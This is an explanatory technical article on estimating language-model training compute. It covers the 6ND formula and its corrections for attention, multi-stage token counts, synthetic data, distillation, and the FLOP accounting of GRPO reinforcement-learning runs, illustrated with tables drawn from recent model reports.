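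With this correction, the error falls as the models get wider, as expected. All these errors are small compared with the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for a "confident" estimate. Correcting for attention at ordinary sequence lengths adds very little accuracy for an outsider who has to guess the number of training tokens.

Many researchers still use the plain formula. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* justifies it on the grounds that its models are dense, meaning that every token uses all the parameters in the layers, and that matrix multiplication accounts for most of their compute. Density determines which N to use. Whether matrix multiplication dominates depends on the sequence length and the width of the model, so it needs checking in each case.

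### Designs that change the count

Grouped-query attention reduces the number of weights but not the number of comparisons, because every head still compares each token with all the earlier ones. The comparisons are therefore a larger fraction of the total compute than in a model of the same width with full-size matrices. 6ND counts the compute from the weights correctly if N is the actual parameter count, not an estimate from the width.

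Other designs reduce the number of comparisons. In a layer with a sliding window, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so the computation per token stops growing once the text is longer than the window. Linear-attention layers replace the comparisons with a running summary of the text. *UNREAL* (2026), which counts operations for models that mix these designs, includes the pairwise term only for layers with global attention, where tokens can attend to the whole text. If one layer in four had global attention and the others had linear attention, the 67% in the first table would fall to about 17%.

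Sparse attention compares each new token with a limited number of selected earlier tokens. If a model selected 2,048, the comparisons for each new token would take about as much compute in a text of 131,072 tokens as in one of 8,192. Selecting the tokens also takes compute, which can still grow with the length of the text if the model has to examine every earlier token to choose.

DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which saves memory when the model generates text. For each earlier token, a layer stores one compressed list of 576 numbers instead of separate keys and values for each of its 128 heads. Every head works directly on this list, which is longer than an ordinary key, so each comparison takes more arithmetic.

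Generating a token takes about 17 million FLOP for each earlier token in the context, summed over the model's 61 layers. Using the 37 billion active parameters takes about another 74 billion FLOP, so the two amounts are equal at between 4,000 and 5,000 tokens of context. At that length, the usual estimate of 2N FLOP per generated token counts only half the compute, which matters for the long rollouts in reinforcement learning.

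The effect is smaller in pretraining, where the model can use ordinary keys and values. Comparing a token with one earlier token then takes about 5 million FLOP across all layers in the forward pass. DeepSeek pretrained the model on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each token has about 2,000 earlier tokens on average, and attention adds about 14% to the FLOP count for the parameters.

Some designs give attention a different width from the rest of the model. In *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, Liao, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters in which attention is narrower than the rest of the layer. The s/(12h) shortcut fails for these models because h no longer describes both parts. Adding parameters to N still works if the calculation uses the attention width.

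Multi-token prediction adds a small module that learns to predict tokens further ahead. Published parameter counts may leave it out, since developers can remove it after training. The 0.5B version of MiniCPM4 has a one-layer module of this kind. If the module scores the whole vocabulary again, as is common, it adds about 18% to the compute per token, mostly from the output table. A one-layer module would add about 7% to the compute per token of the 8B model.

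The factor of six is wrong for a few designs. Diffusion language models learn to restore hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* includes a type that processes both a clean copy and a partly hidden copy of every text. This type needs 12 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, so 6ND would give half the true figure.

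A model can also reuse its parameters for only part of the training run. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a model that processes each text twice during the last quarter of training. The second pass doubles the compute for that quarter, and small added matrices bring the total to 1.253 times that of ordinary training. The measured ratio of training times was similar, at 1.27.

For designs like these and for looped models, starting from the operations in a forward pass is safer than starting from the parameter count. Epoch AI gives the general formula as 3 × operations per forward pass × examples × epochs, which reduces to 6ND in a standard transformer.

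### Recomputed activations

Recomputing activations (intermediate results) increases the number of operations the chips perform, but not the number that training the model requires. Developers often store only the inputs to each group of layers, then rerun the group's forward pass just before its backward pass. Narayanan and colleagues found that groups of one or two layers usually worked best.

With full recomputation, the chips do the work of four forward passes instead of three. This raises the compute for a layer's weights from 72sh² to 4 × 24sh² = 96sh² FLOP per sequence, and for the whole model from 6ND to about 8ND.

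Training compute figures leave out repeated forward passes, but these affect estimates that start from the hardware. Narayanan and colleagues calculated that 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each running at 140 trillion FLOP/s, would need 34 days to train GPT-3. That speed includes the repeated passes, so the chips' total work is 8ND, or 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with the usual estimate of 3.15 × 10^23.

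Utilisation figures differ in the same way. The A100's peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so 140 trillion is 45% of it. Only three-quarters of that work counts towards 6ND, which gives a model utilisation (MFU) of about 34%. Multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed and 45% would overstate GPT-3's training compute by a third. Using 34% instead gives a figure comparable with 6ND.

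## Models trained on trillions of tokens

The percentage error of the 6ND estimate does not depend on the number of training tokens, D, because compute grows in direct proportion to D. *How To Scale Your Model* puts Llama 3 70B at 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens.

The inputs are harder to get right, partly because many developers do not publish D and outsiders have to guess it. A long run also tends to have several stages that use different text and different sequence lengths, whereas 6ND in its plain form describes one uniform run.

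### Guessing D from the 20-to-1 ratio

If a model's token count is unknown, assuming Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter can underestimate its training compute. Setting D = 20N reduces 6ND to 120N², which can be calculated from the model's size alone. For Llama 3 8B, this gives 160 billion tokens and 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, so 6ND gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, 94 times the estimate.

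The error equals the true ratio divided by 20, and for current models it is usually large. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) examines 257 base models (models before any post-training) whose developers state both counts.

| Models | Median tokens per parameter | Underestimate from assuming 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, below 1 billion parameters | 6,800 | 340 times |
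| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 | 52 times |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 | 10.5 times |
| Mixture-of-experts, per active parameter | 1,640 | 82 times |

Using the median for the right size class would reduce the typical error, but it would still be a guess. Developers often train every model in a family on roughly the same amount of text, so the ratio of tokens to parameters falls as the models get larger. For Llama 3 it was 1,875 at 8 billion parameters, 214 at 70 billion and 39 at 405 billion. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all Qwen3 models processed over 30 trillion tokens in a first stage and about 5 trillion in a second. That is about 1,600 tokens per active parameter for Qwen3-235B-A22B (22 billion active parameters) and nearly 12,000 for Qwen3-30B-A3B (3 billion).

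Estimating a model's size from its training compute is no more reliable. Training Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but setting 120N² equal to that figure gives 77 billion parameters, almost ten times the model's actual size.

Published comparisons sometimes misstate how far a model's training exceeds the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives the 2 trillion tokens of Llama 2 7B as about 290 times the recommended ratio, but 290 is the number of tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times that ratio.

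### Why developers train small models for so long

A developer trains a model once, but running it takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters. Training Llama 3 8B took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP more than training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Running Llama 3 8B takes about 1.2 × 10^11 fewer FLOP per token, which offsets the extra training compute after roughly 1.1 trillion tokens. This calculation ignores quality, so the developer still has to check that the smaller model is good enough.

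*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds the cost of inference to the Chinchilla scaling law. When a model is expected to process nearly as many tokens in use as in pretraining, the best choice shifts towards a smaller model trained for longer. In the paper's experiments, quality kept improving as the number of tokens per parameter rose to 10,000, and the paper leaves open whether this continues at higher ratios. It also found that the Chinchilla formula, as originally fitted, overestimates the benefit of extra tokens when the ratio is very high.

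Researchers call this practice overtraining, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is deliberate. Test-time methods provide another reason to overtrain. If a system samples many answers to each question, a smaller model can produce more of them for the same compute, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* finds overtraining beneficial in that setting.

The next table gives counts for some open models from 2025 and 2026. Its sources are the Qwen3 report, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) for Olmo 3, the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

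| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining and mid-training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6.1 trillion | 870 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | over 35 trillion | 1,600 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Solar Open | 12 billion | 20.9 trillion | 1,740 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 360 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
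| AliceAI 80B-A3B | about 3 billion | 18.1 trillion | 6,000 | 3.3 × 10^23 |

The Nemotron count excludes its long-context stage. Yandex used almost as many tokens as Nvidia but only about a twentieth of the compute, because its model has far fewer active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the largest count in a recent report, 45 trillion tokens of text and images.

### Corpus size and tokens processed

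The number of tokens processed in training, D, often differs from the size of the developer's corpus. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a pool of 2.86 trillion candidate tokens for mid-training, from which the developers drew a schedule of 600.5 billion. Using the pool as D would overstate that stage's compute almost fivefold. A run may also stop before completing its schedule. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage that was scheduled for about 8 trillion tokens but stopped after 6.4 trillion. Adding up the planned stages would give about 9.8 trillion tokens, 20% more than the 8.2 trillion processed.

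Published dataset sizes can also be misleading. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of them from datasets that Nvidia released. Motif's tokenizer, the software that splits the text, can merge several words into one token, so it gives a different count for the same documents than Nvidia's does. Adding up Nvidia's published dataset sizes would therefore give the wrong D for Motif 3.

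D can also exceed the size of the corpus, because repeated text counts each time. Often only some of the text repeats, because developers up-weight sources they consider valuable, meaning that they sample them more often. Nvidia did this with filtered PDF documents in the second phase of Nemotron 3 Ultra. If a fraction f of the training tokens comes from a subset that the model processes r times, the number of unique tokens is

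U = D(1 − f + f/r)

With D = 15 trillion, f = 20% and r = 4, this gives 12.75 trillion unique tokens, so an estimate based on unique text would be 15% too low. Text can also repeat between training stages. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) filtered its main corpus again at a higher quality threshold and trained on the selected text for another trillion tokens, which count again in D.

### What repeated tokens are worth

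Training on repeated tokens takes as much compute as training on fresh ones but improves the model less. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repeating the same text for a few epochs made a negligible difference to the model's error compared with using fresh text, and that the benefit of further repetition fell off very quickly after about 16 epochs.

Chai and Xiong measured the value of a repeat more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), using models with 23 to 361 million parameters. They trained each model once on different amounts of fresh text, then used the results to find how much fresh text would have given the same error as a run with repeats. On the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all the repeats fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and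 after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Heavily overtrained models may therefore tolerate more repetition, although 300 is still well below the ratios of many current small models.

About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher error than the single pass. The 6ND formula still counts all of the extra compute those runs used.

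Many scaling laws convert repeated tokens into a smaller number of "effective" tokens to predict a model's error. That number should not be used as D in 6ND. In one of the fits by Huang and colleagues, four epochs on the same data counted as 3.0 to 3.9 epochs of fresh data, so using effective tokens could understate the compute by up to a quarter.

Developers repeat text from the best sources, which are much smaller than the web as a whole. A shortage of raw text is not yet the main reason for repetition, since Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text, far more than any of these models processed.

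### Adding up the stages

Recent training recipes usually start with a long general stage, then change the text, the sequence length or both. In an annealing stage, the developer lowers the learning rate (the size of the updates) towards zero, usually while training on better text. A long-context stage teaches the model to handle longer documents.

Leaving out the later training stages undercounts the tokens slightly for some models and substantially for others. These stages account for 150 billion of Olmo 3 7B's 6.1 trillion tokens, or 2.5%. For SmolLM3, a small open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reports 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in the later ones, so the later stages make up 29% of the total.

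An estimate can also count a stage twice. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 15 trillion general tokens for Llama 3 405B, plus 40 billion for annealing and 800 billion for long contexts. Adding the 800 billion to Meta's published total of 15.6 trillion gives 16.4 trillion, which is 5% too high if Meta's total already includes the long-context tokens.

Longer sequences also raise the cost of attention. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), a model with 259 million parameters processed 10 billion tokens in 27.9 GPU-hours with sequences of 512 tokens, and in 83.4 GPU-hours with sequences of 32,000. The formula 6ND gives the same figure for both runs. A fuller estimate adds up the stages separately:

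C = Σ (6N + Aᵢ) × Dᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the number of tokens in stage i, and Aᵢ is the number of attention operations per token at that stage's sequence length.

Yandex published enough detail to apply this to AliceAI 80B-A3B. The model has about 3 billion active parameters, so 6N is 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token. It is 2,048 wide, and 12 of its 48 layers use full attention. Each of these 12 layers adds about 6 × sequence length × width FLOP per token, if attention is as wide as the rest of the model and the software skips masked pairs. The other 36 layers use a form of linear attention, which adds a small amount of compute that the table leaves out. The compute columns are in units of 10^21 FLOP.

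| Stage | Tokens | Sequence length | Parameters (6ND) | Full attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 17.5 trillion | 8,192 | 315 | 21 | 336 |
| First context extension | 50 billion | 32,768 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Second context extension | 240 billion | 262,144 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 13.6 |
| Reasoning | 280 billion | 131,072 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| All stages | 18.07 trillion | | 325 | 36 | 361 |

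The total is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 11% more than 6ND gives for all the tokens. The last three stages contain 3% of the tokens but use 7% of the compute. In the second extension, attention needs about twice as many operations as multiplying by the parameters does.

These attention figures are probably too high for the later stages, because a stage's stated sequence length is a maximum. In ZGCM-1's "256K" stage of 180.5 billion tokens, 71% of the tokens are in sequences of up to 16,000 tokens and only 17% are in sequences of more than 64,000. The number of active parameters is also uncertain. "About 3 billion" could mean 2.5 to 3.5 billion, which changes the main term by up to 17% either way, more than the whole attention correction.

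The correction for attention is even smaller for a large dense model. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on long sequences only at the end because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, attention takes more compute as sequences get longer. This stage used 800 billion tokens and extended the context from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps. Even if every sequence in this stage had been the maximum length, attention would have added only about 3% to the compute of the whole run.

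Developers no longer always leave long sequences until the end of training. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens from the start and extended them to 1 million after 34 trillion tokens, so the last 11 trillion tokens, almost a quarter of the run, used million-token sequences. The model uses sparse attention, so applying the full-attention formula to those 11 trillion tokens would greatly overestimate their compute.

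Some training stages repair damage done by earlier ones. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that mid-training reduced the Super model's score on a test with 1-million-token texts from 79.9 to 33.5. Nvidia then trained the model on another 9 billion long-context tokens, and the score recovered to 81.0. These extra tokens hardly affect the total, but a sum based on the original plan would omit them.

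### Earlier models and side experiments

Some training runs start from an existing model's weights instead of random ones. Solar Open 2 took compatible weights from the first Solar Open model and then trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Yandex's previous model started from Qwen3-235B-A22B and continued for several trillion tokens. Each trillion tokens of this continued training took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the original Qwen3 training. Epoch AI includes the compute of a pretrained base model in a model's total, so most of the Yandex model's total would be compute that Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

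Estimates of a model's training compute normally leave out experiments, which can be large. Before the final run, Yandex trained four configurations from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each to measure the effect of its data, architecture and settings. Together these runs processed 44% as many tokens as the released model. Nvidia's side runs were smaller in proportion. It trained three branches on 74 billion tokens each to test whether a more precise number format would reduce the error.

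### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train on synthetic text, which another model has written or rewritten. Writing takes only forward passes, so it costs about 2 × the writing model's active parameters × the number of tokens written. A 30-billion-parameter model that writes 1 trillion tokens uses

2 × 30 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

When rewriting text, the model must also process the original, which doubles the total to 1.2 × 10^23 if the original is as long as the new version. Generating text that the developer later discards also adds compute, although that text is not counted in D.

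The compute used to write the training text, as a fraction of the main run's compute, is one third × (writer's active parameters / trained model's active parameters) × (tokens written / training tokens). If a model of the same size wrote the entire corpus and the trained model used it once, the writing would add a third to the main run's compute. Training for more epochs on the same text requires no additional compute for writing.

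Solar Open's developers generated 4.5 trillion tokens with their own Solar Pro 2 and other open models, for a pretraining run of 19.7 trillion tokens. With 12 billion active parameters, the model took 1.42 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. The compute needed to generate the synthetic text depends on the size of the models used.

| Average active parameters of the writing models | Compute for 4.5 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Relative to the pretraining run |
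|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2.7 × 10^22 | 2% |
| 12 billion | 1.1 × 10^23 | 8% |
| 30 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 19% |
| 100 billion | 9.0 × 10^23 | 63% |

These figures exclude the compute used for reading input, generating text that was later discarded, and attention. The share of synthetic text rose from 10% in the first phase of pretraining to a peak of 64%. Mid-training added another 1.15 trillion tokens, about 80% of them synthetic, so generating all the synthetic text probably took more compute than these figures show.

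Generating small specialised datasets takes very little compute by comparison. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia used Qwen3-235B-A22B to write 5.4 million summaries of court cases. Even if each case and its summary totalled 10,000 tokens, this would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.04% of the pretraining compute.

When several models train on the same synthetic data, it is unclear which model's total should include the compute used to generate it. Nvidia's own models and Motif 3 were both trained on data Nvidia released, part of which is synthetic. Adding all the compute used to generate that part to every model's total would count the same operations several times.

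### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). The student may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, instead of learning only which token came next. The teacher then has to process the same text, which adds a forward pass of 2 × its active parameters per token. The ratio of this extra compute to the student's 6N is the teacher's active parameters divided by three times the student's. A teacher three times as large as the student therefore doubles the compute.

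*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 1B has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, with the outputs of two larger teacher models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, as targets. Training the student took about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. If both teachers had processed all 9 trillion tokens, their forward passes would have taken 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 21 times as much. Even if they had processed only 5% of the tokens, they would have used slightly more compute than the student's training.

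A developer can avoid most of this computation by saving the teacher's outputs while training the teacher. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that Meta did this for Muse Glimmer, recording the top 256 outputs for each token while pretraining a model named Muse Spark. Those forward passes were already part of Muse Spark's training, so the student needed no separate ones. At two bytes per value, the recorded outputs for a trillion tokens take up about 500 terabytes. They cover only text that the teacher has already processed, so the teacher would have to run again on any new text for the student.

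## Counting the operations in a reinforcement-learning run

In pretraining, each token goes through the model once forward and once backward, which takes 6N FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes the text and may then process it several more times before the update is complete. The compute of an RL run is therefore kNT, where T is the number of tokens in the rollouts and k depends on the passes the run makes. Recent papers use values of k between 6 and 10, and a run that makes all the usual passes needs about 12. The choice of k can change the estimate for a single run by a factor of two.

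### One step of GRPO

Many recent papers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train 63 models on mathematics problems.

A step begins with the model writing a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. A checker then scores them, giving 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not. From these scores, the software calculates an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

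advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable.

To control the size of this change, the software divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a set range (0.8 to 1.2 for Tan and colleagues). The ratio matters because developers often make several updates from one batch of answers. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for example, generated answers in batches of 256 questions and updated the model in batches of 64, so by the second update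 the model had already changed since writing the answers.

Some runs also penalise the model for moving too far from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. Calculating the penalty requires running the reference model on every answer as well.

### The cost of each pass

| Pass | FLOP per token | When a run needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | 2N | Always |
| Recomputing the old probabilities | 2N | If the run does not use the probabilities recorded during generation |
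| Running the reference model | 2N | If the run penalises distance from a frozen copy |
| Updating the model | 6N | Always |

Generating an answer one token at a time is much slower than processing a finished text, but it takes about the same number of operations per token if the software stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens.

Some developers run the training program over the finished answers once before the first update to recompute the probability of each token. The generating software can record these probabilities as it picks the tokens, but developers often use separate programs for generation and training, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. For example, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, generated answers with vLLM and trained with PyTorch. A run that makes only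 one update per batch can skip the extra pass, because the update's own forward pass gives the same values.

Checking a mathematical answer against a known solution takes negligible compute, so the total for generation and the update is 8N operations per token. Adding either a reference model or recomputed probabilities brings the total to 10N, and adding both brings it to 12N.

### Which passes the papers count

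Tan and colleagues count only the update, so their estimate is 6NT. Their settings include a penalty for distance from a reference model, which means the runs needed at least 10N operations per token, or 12N if the software also recomputed the old probabilities. The published figures would then be 50% to 60% of the full count.

This omission does not affect the paper's main result about how quickly errors fall as compute grows, because multiplying every compute figure by the same number shifts a line on a logarithmic plot sideways without changing its slope. The omission does matter when a reader compares the paper's totals with pretraining compute, or with totals from a study that counts generation.

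Limozin and colleagues use 8NT for their runs, which had no reference model because they dropped the penalty. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which uses chess as a small-scale test of training methods, counts generation, the reference model and the update. It estimates 10NT, or 8NT without a reference model.

Two other papers separately count the tokens sampled in generation and the tokens used in the update, since the two numbers may differ. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the compute for each step as 2N × sampled tokens + 6N × updated tokens. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) does the same for a customer-service agent and adds a term for a separate model that scores the agent's progress.

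| Study | Estimate | Passes counted | Text counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 6NT | Update | Tokens processed in each step |
| Limozin and colleagues | 8NT | Generation, update | Answers only |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 10NT | Generation, reference model, update | Prompts and answers |
| Setlur and colleagues | 2N × sampled + 6N × updated | Generation, update | Prompts and answers |
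| Gill and colleagues | 2N × generation + 6N × training + scoring model | Generation, update, scoring | All text read or written during generation; surviving rollouts in training |

A figure of 10NT is ambiguous unless the paper lists the passes, since it can include either a reference-model pass or a pass to recompute probabilities. The choice of k also changes RL's share of total compute. If compute for the other stages is held fixed, a 30% share at k = 10 becomes about 20% at k = 6 and 34% at k = 12.

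### From prompts and answers to a total

Limozin and colleagues publish all the figures needed to count the operations in one short run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, for 50 steps. Each step used 128 questions with 8 answers per question, and they give the average answer length as 4,200 tokens.

50 steps × 128 questions × 8 answers = 51,200 answers

51,200 answers × 4,200 tokens = 215 million tokens

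8 FLOP per parameter per token × 7 × 10^9 parameters × 2.15 × 10^8 tokens = 1.20 × 10^19 FLOP

Before RL, they fine-tuned the model for three epochs on about 46,000 worked solutions of the same average length. At six operations per parameter per token, this took 2.43 × 10^19 FLOP, about twice as much as the RL stage.

Answer length is the least certain input, because it changes during training. In the team's longer run of 500 steps, answers began at about 5,000 tokens and shortened to about 3,700. If the answers in the short run had averaged 5,000 tokens, its RL compute would have been 19% higher. An outsider who knew only the maximum length of 8,192 tokens and used it would get 2.35 × 10^19 FLOP, almost double the published estimate.

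The number of answers varies far more between runs than k does. Li and colleagues trained for 400 steps with 256 questions per step and 32 answers per question, or about 3.3 million answers. That is 64 times as many as in the 50-step run, although their answers were shorter, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The number of steps is therefore of little use without the batch size, group size and average answer length.

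The choice of k can also distort comparisons between training methods. Limozin and colleagues compare their pipeline with ReLIFT, which alternates between RL and supervised fine-tuning. By their count, ReLIFT took 8.76 × 10^19 FLOP, 2.4 times as much as fine-tuning followed by 50 RL steps. Counting only the updates would reduce the ratio to 2.0, and counting 12N per token would raise it to 3.1. ReLIFT spends nearly all its compute on RL, so its total depends more strongly on k. The order of the two methods stays the same, but it could reverse if their totals were closer.

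### The RL ratio for a model of fixed size

Dividing RL compute by pretraining compute gives

RL ratio = kNT / 6ND = (k/6) × (T/D)

where D is the number of pretraining tokens. Because N cancels if the same model goes through both stages, an outsider who has the two token counts can estimate the ratio without knowing the model's size.

At k = 8, each rollout token takes as much compute as 1.33 pretraining tokens. Matching the compute of 15 trillion pretraining tokens would take 15 × 6/8 = 11.25 trillion rollout tokens. At 4,200 tokens per answer, that is about 2.7 billion answers, or eight answers to each of 335 million questions. Developers can ask the same question many times, so the number of distinct questions could be smaller.

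The next table applies each value of k to the 50-step run and to this 15-trillion-token comparison.

| k | Passes counted | RL compute of the 50-step run (FLOP) | Rollout tokens that match 15 trillion pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Update | 0.90 × 10^19 | 15 trillion |
| 8 | Generation, update | 1.20 × 10^19 | 11.25 trillion |
| 10 | Generation, update, and either a reference model or recomputed probabilities | 1.51 × 10^19 | 9 trillion |
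| 12 | All four | 1.81 × 10^19 | 7.5 trillion |

For a model of this size pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the 50-step run would have an RL ratio of (8/6) × (2.15 × 10^8 / 1.5 × 10^13), or about 0.002%. Small academic runs like this one are weak evidence of how much RL a large developer does.

N does not cancel when the models being compared differ in size. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with 8 and 32 billion parameters to plan trips. The larger model took 7.6 × 10^20 FLOP to reach 90% of its best score, while the smaller one reached the same score with 2.1 × 10^20. Their compute differed by a factor of about 3.6 and their parameter counts by a factor of 4. If the estimate is proportional to parameters times tokens, the smaller model needed roughly 10% more tokens, and its saving came from having fewer parameters.

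### Discarded and reused answers

GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of answers. If all the answers receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. This often happens when questions are very hard or very easy. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each, and they note that ordinary RL on such problems usually produces no learning signal. Li and colleagues derived an upper limit on the progress from one update that is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the model's chance of answering correctly. The limit is highest when a is 50% and zero when a is 0% or 100%.

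If the model answers a question correctly with probability a, the chance that all g answers in a group receive the same score is a^g + (1 − a)^g. For eight answers, this is under 1% when the model is right half the time, 43% when it is right 90% of the time, and 92% when it is right 99% of the time. Developers may therefore discard more groups as the model improves, unless they supply harder questions.

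Some software drops these groups before the update. If it keeps a fraction q of the generated tokens, the run takes 2N + 6qN operations per generated token, so q = 0.5 gives 5N instead of 8N. Software that keeps the groups still performs the full update on them, so the count remains 8N even though their scores have no effect.

The same run takes more compute per token if T counts only the tokens used in the update, because the figure then includes generating the discarded tokens. It becomes (2/q + 6)N per token, or 10N when q = 0.5. Both ways of counting give the same total. At q = 0.5, using 8N per token would overstate the total by 60% if T were the generated tokens and understate it by 20% if T were the trained ones.

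Reusing answers increases the compute needed for the update. The algorithm of Li and colleagues allows the model to train on the same batch more than once. With u complete passes over the batch, a run without a reference model takes (2 + 6u)N operations per token, which is 14N for two passes and 26N for four. Splitting a batch into smaller ones does not add compute. Four updates of 64 questions each make only one pass over a batch of 256 questions, so the number of updates alone does not determine u.

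An estimate may also have to include the compute used to generate answers before the run. Setlur and colleagues first sampled answers from the starting model until they had a correct one for each problem, then used the opening part of each correct answer as a hint during RL. If a model with N parameters takes R attempts of D tokens each to produce a correct answer, finding it takes 2RND FLOP. At R = 1,000, this is over 300 times the 6ND needed to train on the answer once. Even with this compute included, their method needed only about half as much compute as the best alternative they tested to reach the same training score.

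Limozin and colleagues count only the 6ND for training on the solutions in their fine-tuning stage and leave out the compute DeepSeek-R1 needed to write them. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so writing a solution takes about 1.8 times as much compute as training the 7-billion-parameter model on it once.

### Critics, judges and simulated users

GRPO uses the average score of the group to judge whether an answer did better than expected. Older methods often train a separate network, called a critic, to predict the score from the text so far. A critic with M parameters typically adds 2M FLOP per token for prediction and 6M for training. A critic as large as the main model therefore raises the total from 8N to 16N FLOP per token, or from 12N to 20N.

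Tasks without a checkable answer may need another language model as a judge. A judge with J parameters takes 2J FLOP for each token it reads or writes. For a 7-billion-parameter model, generation and the update together take 56 billion FLOP per token. A 30-billion-parameter judge would add 60 billion FLOP per token just by reading the answer, more than doubling the compute of the run. N then no longer cancels in the RL ratio, because the ratio also depends on J.

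Gill and colleagues used a commercial text encoder to help predict, partway through a rollout, whether the agent would succeed. The encoder's developer does not publish its number of parameters, so to estimate its compute they assumed it had 8.19 billion, as many as the agent. The encoder read 2.4% to 3.0% as many tokens as the agent processed during generation, so even a large error in this assumption would change the total by only a few percent.

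Their estimate excludes GPT-4o mini, the model that played the customer in each conversation. Training an agent to deal with people or with other software can require many calls to other models, which a count based on the agent's own tokens leaves out.

### Prompts and long answers

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts the prompt once for every answer in the group. This matches the update step, where software usually processes each answer with its own copy of the prompt, but during generation the software can process the prompt once and share the result across the group.

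Tan and colleagues allow up to 2,048 tokens for the prompt and 4,096 for the answer. At those maximum lengths, a group of eight answers to one prompt has 49,152 tokens if the prompt is counted eight times and 34,816 if it is counted once. Processing the prompt only once reduces the compute for generation by 29%, but reduces the total, at 8N per token, by only 7%. Limozin and colleagues leave out prompts, which would make the total a third too low at these lengths.

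Limozin and colleagues argue that including prompts would raise all their estimates by the same proportion. This is only approximately true, because the methods they compare produce answers of different lengths. A 200-token prompt would add 9% to the compute for a 2,200-token answer and 5% to that for a 4,200-token one. This difference is too small to change how the methods rank.

Prompts matter much more in the runs of Setlur and colleagues, where the hint becomes part of the prompt and can reach 12,000 to 14,000 tokens. The hints also cut the average number of tokens sampled per batch to less than half that of ordinary RL, so two runs with the same number of steps and answers could differ widely in compute.

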